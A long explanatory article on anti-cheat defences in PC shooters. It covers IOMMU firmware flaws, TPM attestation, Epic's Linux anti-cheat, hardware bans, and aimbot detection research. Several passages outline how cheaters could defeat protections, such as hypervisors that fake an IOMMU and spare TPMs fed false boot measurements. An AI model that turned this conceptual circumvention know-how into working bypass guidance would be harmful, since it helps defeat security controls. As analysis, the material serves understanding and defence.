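AMD told CERT/CC that the flaw did not affect it, although Gigabyte's list includes boards for AMD processors. American Megatrends, a major supplier of firmware, said the problem was outside its code. Both statements would make sense if the mistake was in the parts of the firmware that the board makers wrote or configured themselves, but the note does not identify the faulty code. Fourteen of the 24 companies listed in the note, including Dell, HP and Lenovo, have the status "unknown", so the flaw may have affected more boards than those in the table.

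CERT/CC had informed the four manufacturers on 14 August, which gave them about four months to prepare updates before publication. Installing the new firmware was not always enough, as ASUS also told owners to change the IOMMU setting to "Enable with Full Protection" afterwards.

Gigabyte rated the flaw 6.8 out of 10, a medium severity. The rating reflects the attacker's need for physical access to the computer, which is an obstacle for someone trying to break into a company's PCs. A cheater already has that access to his own PC, and he has a reason not to install the update.

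Riot therefore made some players install it. Mohamed, who announced the policy on Riot's website, says that Vanguard keeps these players from launching Valorant until they update their firmware or turn on the missing protections. Riot restricts an account or a particular PC after detecting "suspicious hardware behavior or statistical anomalies". It may restrict players it does not suspect of cheating if their PCs are configured too much like the ones cheaters use to avoid detection.

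PC Gamer later described the updates as a requirement to play Valorant, which is broader than the policy Mohamed announced. The narrower policy is reasonable because updating firmware is a nuisance and most people with a faulty board have never owned a cheat card. But it works only if Riot notices something odd about the cheater's PC, so a careful cheater might never have to update. Mohamed says Riot was considering requiring the updates for everyone ranked Ascendant or above, near the top of Valorant's ladder. Riot would then not need to pick out suspicious PCs in those matches.

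Mohamed also claims that the flaw would have "completely nullified" all existing technology for detecting and preventing DMA cheats if it had gone unnoticed. The flaw did not affect every board, but one widely available faulty model could be enough, because cheaters can choose which board to buy and sellers can advise them. Mohamed's claim that closing the gap neutralised "an entire class of previously untouchable cheats" seems to have been premature. If the reports from May 2026 are right, cheaters were still using disguised cards in Valorant five months after the flaw became public.

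### The Vanguard update of May 2026

On 19 May 2026, an X user called ogisada wrote that a new Vanguard update had blocked most DMA cards disguised as SATA or NVMe storage devices (quoted in PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat*, 2026). According to the post, once players restarted in response to an IOMMU warning, the card's firmware was "completely unusable", even with Vanguard uninstalled, and the only remedy was to reinstall the operating system.

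Two days later, Riot replied with a photograph of a pile of cheat hardware and the words "congrats to the owners of a brand new $6k paperweight". Many people took this as an admission that Vanguard was destroying equipment. *Riot Games Updates Vanguard to Fight DMA Cheats* (Таран, 2026) repeated a claim from another X account that Vanguard corrupted the cards' firmware. Notebookcheck criticised Riot for disabling users' hardware remotely. Windows Central's *Congrats to the owners of a brand new $6k paperweight* (2026) reported that some players thought Vanguard was wrecking whole PCs.

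Riot denied this on 22 May, saying that Vanguard "does not damage hardware or disable your devices" (Landymore, 2026, *Riot Games Denies Using Anti-Cheat Software That Bricks Hackers’ Computers*). Vanguard had only made the cards useless for Valorant.

GamerFocus' *La actualización Vanguard de Valorant "brickea" dispositivos de trampa para PC* prints a Spanish translation of Riot's full statement. Riot says the update enforces protections such as the IOMMU for accounts that use DMA cheat devices, so that the cards cannot read the game's memory. If a card's read attempts continue, the PC may report hardware faults or become unstable, which Riot calls normal behaviour for an IOMMU. The owner can turn the IOMMU off to make the card work again, but then can't play Riot's games.

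The evidence mostly supports Riot. Microsoft warns that forbidden DMA can cause an IOMMU fault and possibly crash Windows, at least before Windows has started the device's driver. The claims about corrupted firmware came from posts on X. Tom's Hardware reports that users said everything worked again after they reinstalled the operating system. Reinstalling Windows would not repair damaged firmware on a separate card, so those reports are evidence against lasting damage.

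It is less clear why anyone would have to reinstall Windows if turning off the IOMMU is enough. Vanguard may have changed a Windows setting that stayed in place after the player uninstalled it, but Riot's statement doesn't mention this. Riot also said it "would not, and cannot" affect a PC in any other way. Players can choose to believe the promise that it would not, but "cannot" is hard to accept because a kernel driver can do much more than enforce the IOMMU.

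Riot has not disclosed how Vanguard identified the cards. PC Gamer treats ogisada's explanation about disguised storage devices as likely because Riot did not dispute it, while Tom's Hardware calls it a rumour. The explanation is at least technically plausible, because Microsoft's drivers for SATA and NVMe controllers support the IOMMU's restrictions. Windows can therefore confine a card disguised as one of these devices while real drives keep working.

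Riot's statement gives no number of blocked cards, and the claim that the update stopped most of the disguised ones comes from ogisada. Sheep Esports reported on 28 May that cards might work again with the IOMMU off, in games other than Valorant that don't require it. These reports all date from the first days after the update, too early to show whether cheat developers could find another disguise for Valorant. FACEIT acknowledges in its *Windows Security Requirements FAQ* that no anti-cheat stops every cheat before it affects a match, but it expects its hardware requirements to push cheat developers towards rarer and more expensive methods.

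### When the owner controls the firmware

The IOMMU applies whatever tables the software gives it, and on a gaming PC the owner chooses that software. If the owner openly turns the IOMMU off, an anti-cheat can detect this and keep the game from starting. An owner who only makes the IOMMU appear to be on is much harder to deal with.

A skilled attacker could install modified firmware that reports DMA protection as active but leaves memory open to his card during start-up. The faulty boards of 2025 did the same by accident, even with all the relevant settings turned on. An anti-cheat that relies on the firmware's report would accept the modified version too. The TPM does not solve this by itself, because the firmware records whether the protection is off, and a modified version can leave out that entry. A remote server would need separate evidence of which firmware the PC had run.

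The attacker could also run a hypervisor beneath Windows. The hypervisor can control the real IOMMU and give Windows an emulated one. Windows would then correctly set the emulated IOMMU's tables to block the card, but the real IOMMU's tables would let the card read the game's memory.

Even a properly configured IOMMU has to let each device reach the memory it needs, and it grants access in whole pages. If Windows puts other data on the same page as a device's buffer, the device can read that data too. The IOMMU also controls only requests from devices, so it can't stop someone from attaching equipment to the wires between the processor and the memory chips.

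Modified firmware is harder to sell than a card. It has to match the buyer's motherboard, and a mistake can leave the PC unable to start. These problems matter less to an expert working for himself, who can choose the board and keep trying until it works.

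## 2021 to 2026: making the computer prove how it started

Because modified firmware can falsely report that a protection is on, game companies have turned to the TPM's signed record of how the PC started. Software can add to this record but is not supposed to be able to erase or rewrite it until the PC restarts.

### A record that only grows

The technique is called measured boot. Before a piece of start-up software runs, the piece before it computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and sends this to the TPM. The TPM keeps the results in registers, and software cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only extend a register, which means that the TPM calculates

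new value = hash(old value, measurement).

Suppose that, instead of using a real hash, the TPM updates a register by multiplying its old value by 7, adding the measurement and keeping the last three digits. The register starts at 0. The table compares a normal start with one in which a cheater has modified the kernel, changing its measurement from 45 to 46.

| Stage | Normal measurement | Register | Measurement with modified kernel | Register |
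|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware measures the boot manager | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Boot manager measures the kernel | 45 | 129 | 46 | 130 |
| Kernel measures the first driver | 80 | 983 | 80 | 990 |

The last measurement is the same in both cases, but the final value differs because each value depends on the one before it. Changing the order of the measurements would also change the final value.

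With this simple rule, the modified kernel could still hide the change by sending 73 instead of 80, which would bring the register back to 983. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a number, so the final value identifies the whole sequence.

The modified kernel can misreport everything that loads after it, but it cannot remove its own measurement, because the boot manager sent that to the TPM before the kernel started. The same is true of every earlier stage except the first code in the firmware, which no earlier software measures. An owner who replaces that code can send the TPM any measurements he chooses.

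The number 983 alone doesn't show a server which software ran, so the PC also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The log is in ordinary memory, where a cheat can alter it, but the server can recalculate the register from the log and compare the result with the TPM's value. If the cheat has changed the 46 to 45, the two values no longer match.

### What the server checks

To request a report, the server sends the PC a fresh random number. The TPM signs the number together with the register values, and the PC returns the signed report and the log. Without the random number, a cheater could save a report from a normal startup and reuse it for later requests.

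He could also create a key of his own and sign an invented report. Garrett (2026), in *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable*, describes the safeguard against this. Every TPM has an endorsement key, and the TPM's maker signs a certificate for that key. A server with a list of the makers' own keys can therefore verify that a report came from a real TPM. (The TPM usually signs the report with a second key, after proving to the server that it holds both.)

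Some cheats use a hypervisor to imitate a TPM and give the anti-cheat innocent-looking answers. In *Yes for DRM*, excors (2025), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, says Valorant uses attestation to detect these cheats. An imitation TPM can calculate the right register values, but it lacks a key certified by a TPM maker.

The server still has to decide whether the measurements are acceptable. In *Yes for DRM*, another LWN reader, Cyberax (2025), objects that nobody can calculate the expected hashes in advance for an arbitrary PC. A TPM can show that a PC is running the same software as before, which suits a company that set up its employees' laptops itself. But a cheater can tamper with a PC while installing the system, so there may never be a clean start to compare with.

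Secure Boot makes the server's decision easier. The firmware runs a boot manager only if its signature matches an accepted key, and the boot manager is expected to check the kernel the same way. An owner can turn Secure Boot off or, as a Slashdot commenter pointed out, install his own keys and sign whatever he wants. But measured boot records whether Secure Boot was on and which keys the PC accepted. The server can then approve any kernel with a signature it trusts, without knowing the hash of every version. This answers much of Cyberax's objection, although firmware still varies between PCs.

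Riot's two main games offer some evidence that Secure Boot works. Both use Vanguard, but only Valorant requires Secure Boot on Windows 11. Koskinas reports that bootkits are more popular among League of Legends cheaters, and he attributes this partly to the missing requirement. The comparison is imperfect because memory-reading cards are of little use in League of Legends, so its cheaters would rely more on other methods anyway.

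Even a perfect record of how a computer started does not cover what happens afterwards. If the owner loads a vulnerable signed driver an hour later, the boot measurements stay the same. They also cannot reveal an undiscovered flaw in a trusted kernel.

### From Valorant to Call of Duty

Valorant was early to require these features. In August 2025, excors wrote that it had required Secure Boot for at least four years, apparently for everyone on Windows 11. On Windows 10, the rule applied only to players whose behaviour had looked suspicious, so Riot shut out only some of the honest players with older PCs.

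When Vanguard came to League of Legends in 2024, some players had trouble meeting the TPM requirement. PC Gamer explained that many motherboards prompt owners who turn on the TPM to switch to the newer UEFI start-up mode. If Windows is on a disk with the older partition format, the PC won't start after the switch. Microsoft has a free tool that can usually convert the disk without erasing it, but an owner who doesn't know this beforehand may reasonably think the game has broken the computer.

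Other large publishers followed in 2025. In August, Activision introduced TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot checks in Call of Duty: Black Ops 6 to test them before Black Ops 7 was released, according to the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard. The group says the change will reduce cheating but gives no figures. Battlefield 6 also required Secure Boot, and Slashdot reported that one of the game's developers had apologised for this. In June 2026, EA was still only warning players about the game's TPM requirement.

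An expert can falsify what Windows reports to a game about these features. Black Ops 7 added a check by a remote server. Sims, in *Microsoft's new gaming anti-cheat could ping your PC to the cloud*, reports that the check uses Microsoft Azure Attestation, a service that relies on the TPM to confirm that a PC loaded only trusted software at startup.

Sims worries about PCs contacting Microsoft every time they start, and about harmless software failing the check. He also sees an advantage in attestation not needing kernel access itself. He suggests it could replace Secure Boot, but that would be difficult on players' PCs because the server could no longer rely on signatures and would have to recognise each piece of start-up software by its hash.

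In February 2026, Epic Games made the TPM compulsory for Fortnite tournaments on PC, along with the IOMMU.

### Vanguard stops watching all day

Vanguard originally had to load with Windows to see which drivers ran before the game. Boot measurements alone could not replace this monitoring, because Windows keeps loading drivers while it runs. Microsoft solved the problem with the Runtime Driver Attestation Report. According to Koskinas, Windows now also records a measurement in the TPM of every driver it loads after start-up.

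Suppose a cheater loads a vulnerable driver, uses it to plant his cheat, and unloads it before starting Valorant. Vanguard wasn't running when the driver loaded, but it can request the list of drivers that have loaded since the PC started. The cheat may be able to delete the driver from that list, but it can't undo the change to the TPM's register, so the shortened list no longer matches the register's value. The list contains only each driver's name and hash, which tells Riot much less about the owner than a search of his files or open windows would.

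Riot began offering Vanguard on demand on 24 June 2026, according to Notebookcheck. In this mode, the driver starts with the game and stops when the player finishes. The PC must run Windows 11 version 25H2 or later, with Secure Boot, TPM 2.0, the IOMMU and memory integrity turned on. Each of these covers something the driver report cannot. Secure Boot keeps out bootkits that could falsify the report, the IOMMU guards against malicious expansion cards, and memory integrity guards against unauthorised kernel code. Turning on the Windows feature that memory integrity depends on also activates Microsoft's driver blocklist.

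The version requirement also excludes older versions of Windows. Koskinas says cheaters install these to exploit their missing protections and known flaws.

About 35% of Riot's players already met all the requirements when the option appeared, and about 3% had hardware that could not meet them. The other 62% or so would have to change settings or update Windows. Koskinas says the share that qualifies is growing by one to two per cent a month. If he means percentage points and the pace holds, half of all players would qualify in roughly 8 to 16 months.

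Jacobs, in *Riot's always-on anti-cheat is finally getting an off switch*, describes the change as trading constant oversight for stronger baseline security. That is fair, and Riot does not seem to have given up much. A driver whose flaw nobody has reported will look harmless in the attestation report, but Vanguard's own list would have missed it too.

Owners gain less than the headlines suggested, because Vanguard still runs in the kernel during every match, with the same access as before. It is now absent for the rest of the day, when an attacker might have exploited a flaw in it. Riot anticipated this change in an August 2024 post, quoted by Hernandez, which said that Windows would eventually be able to protect its own kernel.

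The requirements are optional for most players, who can keep Vanguard running from start-up instead. Koskinas expects them to stay optional except in the most competitive parts of the games, at the highest ranks and on the "strangest devices".

### Easy Anti-Cheat without a driver

Epic has not used a kernel driver on Linux. Anyone can change the Linux kernel's source code and build a modified version, so an anti-cheat driver could be running inside a kernel altered to give it false information. In 2022, Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, said the company lacked confidence that it could fight cheating across Linux's many kernel configurations, according to Digital Trends' *Epic is rebuilding its anti-cheat tech to finally bring Fortnite to Linux*.

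Easy Anti-Cheat had supported games written for Linux since 2014 and Windows games running on Linux since 2021, but each developer had to turn this support on. Many did not, because the protection was weaker than on Windows. Epic, which owns Easy Anti-Cheat, left Linux support off in its own game, Fortnite.

On 14 October 2026, Epic Games announced a new version, EAC Linux v2, in *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026). It requires the PC to prove that it is running a kernel from a recognised source. Epic explains that measured boot allows an anti-cheat "to know what code ran at boot without running at boot itself".

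During a game, a background service works with small programs that run inside the Linux kernel through a feature called eBPF. The kernel checks these programs before accepting them. They stop other processes from reading or changing the game's memory and look for cheats that load in other ways. The service stops when the player closes the game.

Linux Stans' *Fortnite Is Coming to Linux, But There Is a Catch* (2026) sets out all eight requirements.

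| Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Kernel and separately supplied drivers signed with a recognised key | Keeps out a modified kernel that would give the anti-cheat false data |
| TPM 2.0 | Stores the record of the start |
| Secure Boot, using only recognised keys | Keeps out cheats that load before the kernel |
| Measured boot | Makes sure that the boot software fills in the record |
| IOMMU on and enforcing its limits, except on handhelds | Stops expansion cards from reading the game |
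| Kernel lockdown in integrity mode | Stops even the administrator from loading unsigned drivers or writing to physical memory |
| Kexec off | Prevents a switch to another kernel without a restart |
| BPF security module on | Lets Epic's programs block access to the game's memory |

The rule about kexec deals with a gap in measured boot. Kexec is a Linux function that loads a second kernel while the first is running. An owner could start a recognised kernel, let the TPM record it and then switch to a modified one, and the boot record would still show only the first kernel.

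Epic checks signatures against a list of keys. In October the list had nine, including those of Ubuntu, Fedora and Debian, three widely used versions of Linux. A kernel the owner built himself fails the check, and so does a graphics driver he compiled and signed on his own PC. The player gets an error message but not a ban.

Fortnite reached Linux as a beta on 2 December 2026. Linux Stans' *Fortnite Now Runs on Linux, but Steam Deck Is Locked Out* (2026) reports that Epic had tested five distributions: Bazzite, CachyOS, Fedora, Omarchy and Ubuntu. CachyOS and Omarchy were not on the October list of keys, so Epic has probably extended the list.

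Valve's Steam Deck and Steam Machine, two of the best-known Linux gaming machines, cannot run Fortnite. The Steam Deck has a TPM 2.0, according to Digitec's *Epic Games Launcher is coming to Linux, but 'Fortnite' is not yet*, but Valve's operating system, SteamOS, does not fully support Secure Boot and signed system components. The TPM could record how the machine started, but the record would contain no signature that Epic recognises. Tom's Hardware's *Epic Games brings Fortnite to Linux with EAC v2* quotes Epic as saying "The ball is in Valve's court." Epic says Fortnite will support the devices if Valve adds Secure Boot to their firmware settings and signs SteamOS, or helps to find another solution.

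Linux players also cannot enter Fortnite tournaments, which have additional integrity requirements. That suggests Epic still considers the new system weaker than its Windows protection. In October it had promised only to come "much closer to par".

Some Linux users object to calling this an anti-cheat without kernel access, and they are right that eBPF programs run in the kernel and can see a great deal there. But the kernel rejects eBPF programs it cannot verify as safe, so a mistake in Epic's code is much less likely to give strangers control of the computer, as the Genshin Impact driver did. Epic has not said in its announcements whether outsiders can inspect the code.

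### A genuine TPM in the wrong computer

Matthew Garrett, a Linux firmware and security developer, published an objection the day after Epic's announcement. He accepts that the scheme would work if the server could be sure the measurements were real. The certificate proves that a genuine TPM signed them, but not that this TPM belongs to the computer running the game.

A TPM extends its registers with whatever measurements it receives and cannot check them against what the processor is running. An owner who can reset the TPM without restarting the rest of the PC can return its registers to their starting values, then send it the measurements of a normal start. An owner can also use a separate TPM that took no part in starting the PC.

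In the earlier example, he would run the modified kernel, whose measurement is 46, but send the TPM the measurements 12, 45 and 80. The register would then hold 983. The TPM would sign that value together with the server's random number, the log would match, and the maker's certificate would be genuine, so all the server's checks would succeed. The modified kernel could also give Epic's eBPF programs false information, so the anti-cheat could no longer rely on them to confirm the other requirements. Garrett estimates that the equipment would cost about $20.

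The problem is less serious for a company's own laptops, because the company can record each TPM's endorsement key before handing out the laptop. It could then recognize a report from any other TPM. Epic can't do this with a player's PC. It could remember the first TPM that an account used, but a cheater can use the separate TPM from the first day.

Garrett concedes that the scheme "may be sufficient" in practice. If Epic's servers detect cheating in some other way, they can block that TPM, and the cheater has to get another. He would be surprised if $20 put cheaters off, and the $5,900 card on sale to Valorant players suggests he is right. The work may be a bigger obstacle, since the buyer would need extra hardware and a modified kernel, unless a seller packaged both.

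Epic does not appear to have replied publicly. *Durchbruch für Linux-Gaming* (Gerke, 2026) lists requirements for the December release that are the same as those in October, and none of them ties the TPM to the computer. Epic may have checks on its servers that it has not described.

Riot partly addresses this by requiring players whose accounts it has restricted to use a firmware TPM, which is part of the processor, instead of a cheap separate chip. In principle, a cheater could still forward the server's request to a second, unmodified computer and return its report, but he would have to pay for that computer. Riot accepts either kind of TPM from everyone else, including players who use Vanguard on demand.

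### Bans that stay with the processor

The endorsement key also gives game companies a better way to ban hardware. It is harder to fake than the serial numbers of other components, because the server can verify that the TPM holds the private half of the key, which never leaves the chip. According to excors, Valorant probably uses the TPM mainly to identify banned players' computers.

The cheater can still replace the TPM. Koskinas says that a new separate TPM costs about $5 and takes ten minutes to fit, which is why restricted accounts need a firmware TPM. To escape a ban on a firmware TPM, the cheater has to replace the whole processor. Most cheaters who face this requirement abandon the account, which Koskinas says is usually stolen.

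In the buyer's sum from the first section, such a ban raises *L*, the cost of being caught, from a few dollars to the price of a processor. But the cheater can sell the banned processor. If he sells it for $140 and buys an equivalent used one for $170 (both prices are invented), the ban costs him $30, and he has to do some work to make the swap.

A ban on a processor carries over to whoever buys it used. Morales (2026), in *Buying used CPUs can expose users to existing bans from anti-cheat engines*, warns that buyers cannot check for a ban before paying. Some anti-cheats ban hardware permanently, while others let the ban expire. Expiry limits the harm to innocent buyers, but it also lets a cheater wait out the ban and return on the same machine.

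A public register of banned processors would protect buyers and make it harder for cheaters to sell banned hardware. A cheat developer could also use it to check whether his test machines had been detected, unless the company listed processors only after announcing the bans. Companies could instead lift a ban when a new owner proves that he bought the processor second-hand, although a cheater could try to forge the receipt.

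### Who decides what a PC may run

Many Linux users object to attestation even if it works. They think the owner of a computer should decide which software it runs, and that a game company should not have the power to approve the kernel. Tom's Hardware's *Epic introduces an improved version of anti-cheat for Linux* notes that people often switched to Linux because they distrust large technology companies. A reader's comment on Tom's Hardware's *Epic Games adds Easy Anti-Cheat for ARM devices* gives "I do not trust you!" as the message anti-cheat sends to the owner of a PC.

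Others have more specific complaints. Epic's list of keys could turn into a list of approved distributions, which would put small projects and people who build their own systems at a disadvantage. The list also includes a Microsoft key, which many distributions need to start with Secure Boot on. And if other studios adopt the new version, games that already run on Linux could begin to require Secure Boot.

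Epic has answered several of these points. The keys belong to the distributions, and Epic wants to publish its list as open source and accept additions from others. Developers whose games use the older Linux version can keep it. Epic checks the requirements only when the player starts a protected game. According to Infobae's *Fortnite llegó a Linux en beta* (2026), the company says occasional players don't have to keep their PCs configured this way all the time. An owner can set up a second boot option with an approved kernel for Fortnite and use their own kernel for everything else.

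That is a reasonable compromise for someone who mainly wants to keep his usual system. Some users think few others will mind, because they doubt that many people who build their own kernels also play Fortnite. The compromise does not satisfy someone who objects in principle, because Epic still decides which kernels are acceptable during the game. If banks or video services made similar demands, he might need the approved kernel for much more than a game.

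The objection is hard to resolve because honest owners and cheaters both want the freedom to modify their kernels. A measurement shows only that a kernel is not on the approved list, not whether someone changed it to fix a faulty driver or to see through walls in a game. Cheaters could therefore use any exception made for modified kernels.

Epic describes a different long-term goal, in which the operating system would protect the game from tampering and keep the player's own data out of reach of the game company and its anti-cheat. Epic says earlier attempts, some using virtual machines, have not caught on. Such a system could end much of the spying that players complain about, but owners still could not change the part of their computer that runs the game.

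## Cheats that watch the screen and move the mouse

Attestation can show that a PC started with approved software, and the IOMMU can keep expansion cards out of the game's memory. But even a PC that passes every check has to send a picture to the screen and accept mouse movements, and an aimbot can work with those two connections alone.

### From the picture to the mouse

*Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an aimbot works. A capture card copies the video signal to a second computer, where a vision model draws a box around anything it recognises as a player in each frame and gives the box a confidence score. The aimbot ignores boxes that score below a threshold, 40% by default in the program Wang and colleagues tested. It then calculates how far the view has to turn to put the crosshair on the target, and sends this movement to the gaming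 PC through a device that identifies itself as a mouse. The next frame shows how far off the crosshair still is, so the aimbot can correct its aim.

The gaming PC runs the same software as an honest player's, so its boot measurements are genuine and contain nothing suspicious. The IOMMU doesn't help either, because the capture card needs only the signal from the video cable. Encrypting that signal would not stop the cheat, because a camera can film the screen.

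An anti-cheat has a better chance of detecting the fake mouse, although the device can copy the name of a common model. Even requiring every mouse to authenticate itself would not stop all such cheats. Wang and colleagues mention a prototype that electrically stimulates the player's muscles so that his own hand moves a genuine mouse.

This kind of cheat is very hard to detect on the PC, but it has major limits. It works only from the image on the player's screen, so it can aim at an opponent but can't reveal one behind a wall. It also can't find opponents hidden by smoke, or any opponent while a flash grenade has turned the screen white. Unlike a wallhack, which helps a player throughout the match, a screen-reading aimbot helps only once an opponent is in view.

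A cheat that works from the screen image is easy to maintain. A game update that moves data in memory can break other cheats, but it doesn't affect this kind. Wang and colleagues add that its developer doesn't have to reverse-engineer the game, can start from free vision models, and can use the same cheat in several games.

### Adapters from ordinary shops

Many players use simpler devices that alter their input without analyzing the screen. The best known are the Cronus Zen and the XIM Matrix. T0@st explains in *Activision, Bungie and Ubisoft Cracking Down on Input Device Hardware Modifications* that these adapters connect to a controller, or to a mouse and keyboard, and bypass the console or PC's input checks.

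According to Windows Central, owners of these devices can program scripts that eliminate recoil and exploit aim assist. Recoil is the kick that pushes a gun's aim off target as it fires. If the kick is predictable, a script can move the aim by the opposite amount while the player holds the trigger. Many games give controller users aim assist, for example by slowing the crosshair near an opponent, because a thumbstick is less precise than a mouse. A player who connects a mouse through an adapter that imitates a controller can get both the mouse's precision and aim assist.

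Large shops sell these devices, which makes it harder for Activision to send legal demands to the manufacturer, as it normally does. Epic had some success with legal action. Epic Games (2025) reported that the makers of Cronus had removed scripts for Fortnite and Rocket League from their website. It also warned that players who used the hardware would be banned for cheating. Removing the scripts makes cheating less convenient, but owners can still get scripts elsewhere or write their own.

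Epic also tries to detect the devices. Epic Games' *Why am I receiving a Restricted Hardware Warning in Fortnite?* tells players who get the warning to unplug the device and restart the game. Trying to get around the restriction may lead to a permanent ban.

In February 2026, Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) announced detection for Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 based on "how inputs behave, not which device is plugged in". The software analyses the timing and consistency of a player's input and looks for precision that nobody could achieve with a standard controller or mouse. False device names do not defeat this method, but a script can add small random errors to make its input look more human. Activision began with the most widely used configurations and admitted that it would have to keep adapting. Parreno (2026), in *RICOCHET Is Disabling Cronus Zen And XIM Matrix For Call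 Of Duty*, reported that Cronus archived the Call of Duty section of its Discord server immediately after the announcement.

In March, EA (2026) issued a statement on a wave of Apex Legends bans that had hit users of XIM and Titan devices. Activision expanded its detection in April.

Some players defend the adapters as aids for people with disabilities. Activision replies that the devices exist to give cheaters an edge, and that Call of Duty has its own accessibility settings and supports suitable hardware. Epic names approved alternatives, including Xbox's accessibility controller, but someone who needs an unusual setup could still have trouble.

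By June, Activision was reporting that nearly two-thirds of the players it had temporarily banned for using these devices came back without the scripts. It had started with warnings because people who buy a device in an ordinary shop may assume the game allows it, and a warning could well be enough for them. But the figure relies on Activision's own detection, so it may also include players who learned to hide their scripts.

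The same update restricted PCs that fail Microsoft's remote attestation to one playlist in Black Ops 7 and one in Warzone. An adapter does not affect how the PC starts, so its owner can pass attestation and play in every playlist.

### Withholding hidden opponents

If the server withholds the positions of hidden opponents, no hypervisor or expansion card on the player's side can read them. This is one of the methods in which the server does the checking and does not trust the player's computer. Alangari and Alharbi reproduce Lehtonen's ratings of these methods, which are four out of four for resistance to tampering but only two for lack of overhead, because the server has more to calculate.

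Riot's Fog of War has to send enemy positions slightly early to hide the network delay. If it sends them 80 milliseconds early, a wallhack gives too little warning for a person to react, but an aimbot that reads memory could already start turning toward the enemy.

If the server adjusted this head start to each player's connection, a cheater could delay his own replies to make his connection look slow and receive positions earlier. The developer can limit the head start, but then opponents will appear too late for honest players with slow connections.

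Some information remains on the PC even after the server stops sending it. Games keep an opponent's recent positions to smooth out his movement between updates. If he runs behind a wall at five metres a second, a cheat can extend his path and estimate that he is 2.5 metres further on after half a second. A good player makes a similar but less exact guess, and both are wrong if the opponent stops or turns.

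The positions the server sends with sounds are harder to withhold, because honest players need to hear which direction footsteps come from. Less exact positions would make the footsteps seem to come from the wrong place.

BlackMirror, a research system, does the visibility test on the player's PC instead. It keeps all positions in a protected part of the processor and passes only the visible ones to the graphics card. Alangari and Alharbi report that it stopped standard wallhacks in the shooter Quake II while the game still ran smoothly. But BlackMirror relies on SGX, a feature Intel deprecated in 2021, according to *XGUARDIAN* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026).

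All of these methods have to reveal an opponent once he comes into view, and that is all a screen-reading aimbot needs.

### Judging players by how they aim

The server can also look for cheating in how a player aims, whatever equipment the player uses. XGuardian, built by Zhang and colleagues, does this using the match recordings that a server keeps. An earlier system, BotScreen (2023), checked aim on the player's PC using SGX.

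XGuardian needs only the horizontal and vertical angles of a player's view. For each kill, it takes about 1.5 seconds of these angles and calculates how fast the crosshair moved, how sharply it accelerated and how much it changed direction. A neural network looks for suspicious patterns in these movements. A second model combines the results for all the player's kills in the match and classifies the player as cheating or not.

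Zhang and colleagues tested it on 2,903 Counter-Strike 2 matches from the gaming platform 5EPlay. The data covered 5,486 players, of whom 350 were cheaters according to manually checked labels. Unnoticed cheaters would count as honest.

The paper gives an average "recall" of 88.4% and an average false-positive rate of 5.9%. Recall normally means the share of cheaters caught, but here it is the average of the shares of cheaters and honest players classified correctly, weighted by the number of players in each group. This is the same as accuracy, the share of all players classified correctly, as noted in the paper's appendix. Accuracy is a poor measure when most players are honest. In the main test, a system that never accused anyone would have been 93% accurate, compared with 88.9% for XGuardian.

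The false-positive rate has a similar problem. It equals one minus the paper's weighted precision in every run, so it can't be the share of honest players that XGuardian flagged. Calculating the usual rates from the other published figures shows that, in the main test, XGuardian must have caught about 96 of 127 cheaters (76%) and wrongly flagged about 178 of 1,754 honest players (10%). The same calculation gives a detection rate of only about 30% in one of the paper's five other runs, which used the same data for different purposes.

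Zhang and colleagues also selected 22 cheaters whose aim was close to the honest average on at least one measure, and XGuardian detected 18 of them. But a cheater could resemble honest players on one measure and still stand out on the others, so this was a weak test of deliberate imitation.

Dhinge, Sukum and colleagues (2026), in *Server-side Anti-cheat in FPS games for Aimbot detection*, compared two models on data from Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. A neural network that analyses short sequences of play was 88.6% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 0.97%. A simpler decision tree was 96.2% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 2.68%. Among 9,900 honest players, the network would flag about 96 and the tree about 265. If the network still catches enough cheaters, a company that bans accounts may prefer it despite its lower accuracy, because it would falsely accuse fewer players.

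### Why a good test still accuses honest players

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations, because most players don't cheat. Suppose 1% of 10,000 players cheat, and a test catches 90% of cheaters and wrongly flags 1% of honest players. It flags 90 of the 100 cheaters and 99 of the 9,900 honest players, so more than half of the flagged players are honest.

With XGuardian's recalculated rates, the detector would flag about 76 cheaters and 1,000 honest players, so the share of correct accusations would fall to only about 7%.

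A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If everyone flagged in the illustration took such a test with the same error rates, about 81 cheaters and one honest player would fail both. In practice, the mistakes are often related. An exceptionally good player may look suspicious in every match, so repeating the same test will not clear him.

Zhang and colleagues want people to make the final decision, partly because a banned player can lose items he has paid for. XGuardian shows reviewers which movements looked suspicious. In a small trial, four experienced reviewers judged two players whom XGuardian had wrongly flagged as cheaters. All four cleared the player they judged with XGuardian's explanations, while one reviewer misjudged the other player, whom they judged without explanations. Because the players were different, the trial doesn't show that the explanations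 improved the decisions, but they did not mislead the reviewers.

### Fake opponents on the walls

Screen-reading aimbots are especially hard to recognise from behaviour, because they don't follow opponents through walls and can imitate a person's mouse movements. To detect them, Wang and colleagues' system, AimTrap, replaces some wall textures with slightly altered ones that still look like walls to people but that the aimbot's vision model mistakes for a player. Locking onto several of these decoys exposes the aimbot.

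To make a decoy, the researchers render a wall texture from many distances and angles, under different lighting. They run the vision model on the images and adjust the texture until the model finds a player in almost all of them. They use the opposite procedure to camouflage real players. In their tests, the aimbot targeted the decoys in 96.9% of views and failed to detect the camouflaged players in 85.1%.

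Twenty people then each played one Counter-Strike 2 match honestly and one with the aimbot. AimTrap classified all 40 matches correctly. XGuardian recognised only 3 of the 20 cheating matches and cleared 14 of the 20 honest ones. It misclassified some of the remaining matches and failed to process others. AimTrap's developers ran this comparison with a single aimbot on a map they had built.

The paper's claim about false accusations is also too optimistic. In the honest matches, AimTrap misjudged one of 306 occasions on which a player's aim passed over or near a decoy. AimTrap flags a player after three suspicious occasions, and the paper puts the chance of flagging an honest player at 3.49 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 29 million. That figure is 1/306 cubed, which would be right if each player had only three such occasions. Players averaged 15, and errors on any three would be enough, so the chance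 is about one in 65,000 per match. With the 2.64% error rate from the paper's larger set of recorded aiming movements, it rises to about one in 150. Both estimates also assume that AimTrap's errors about the same player are independent.

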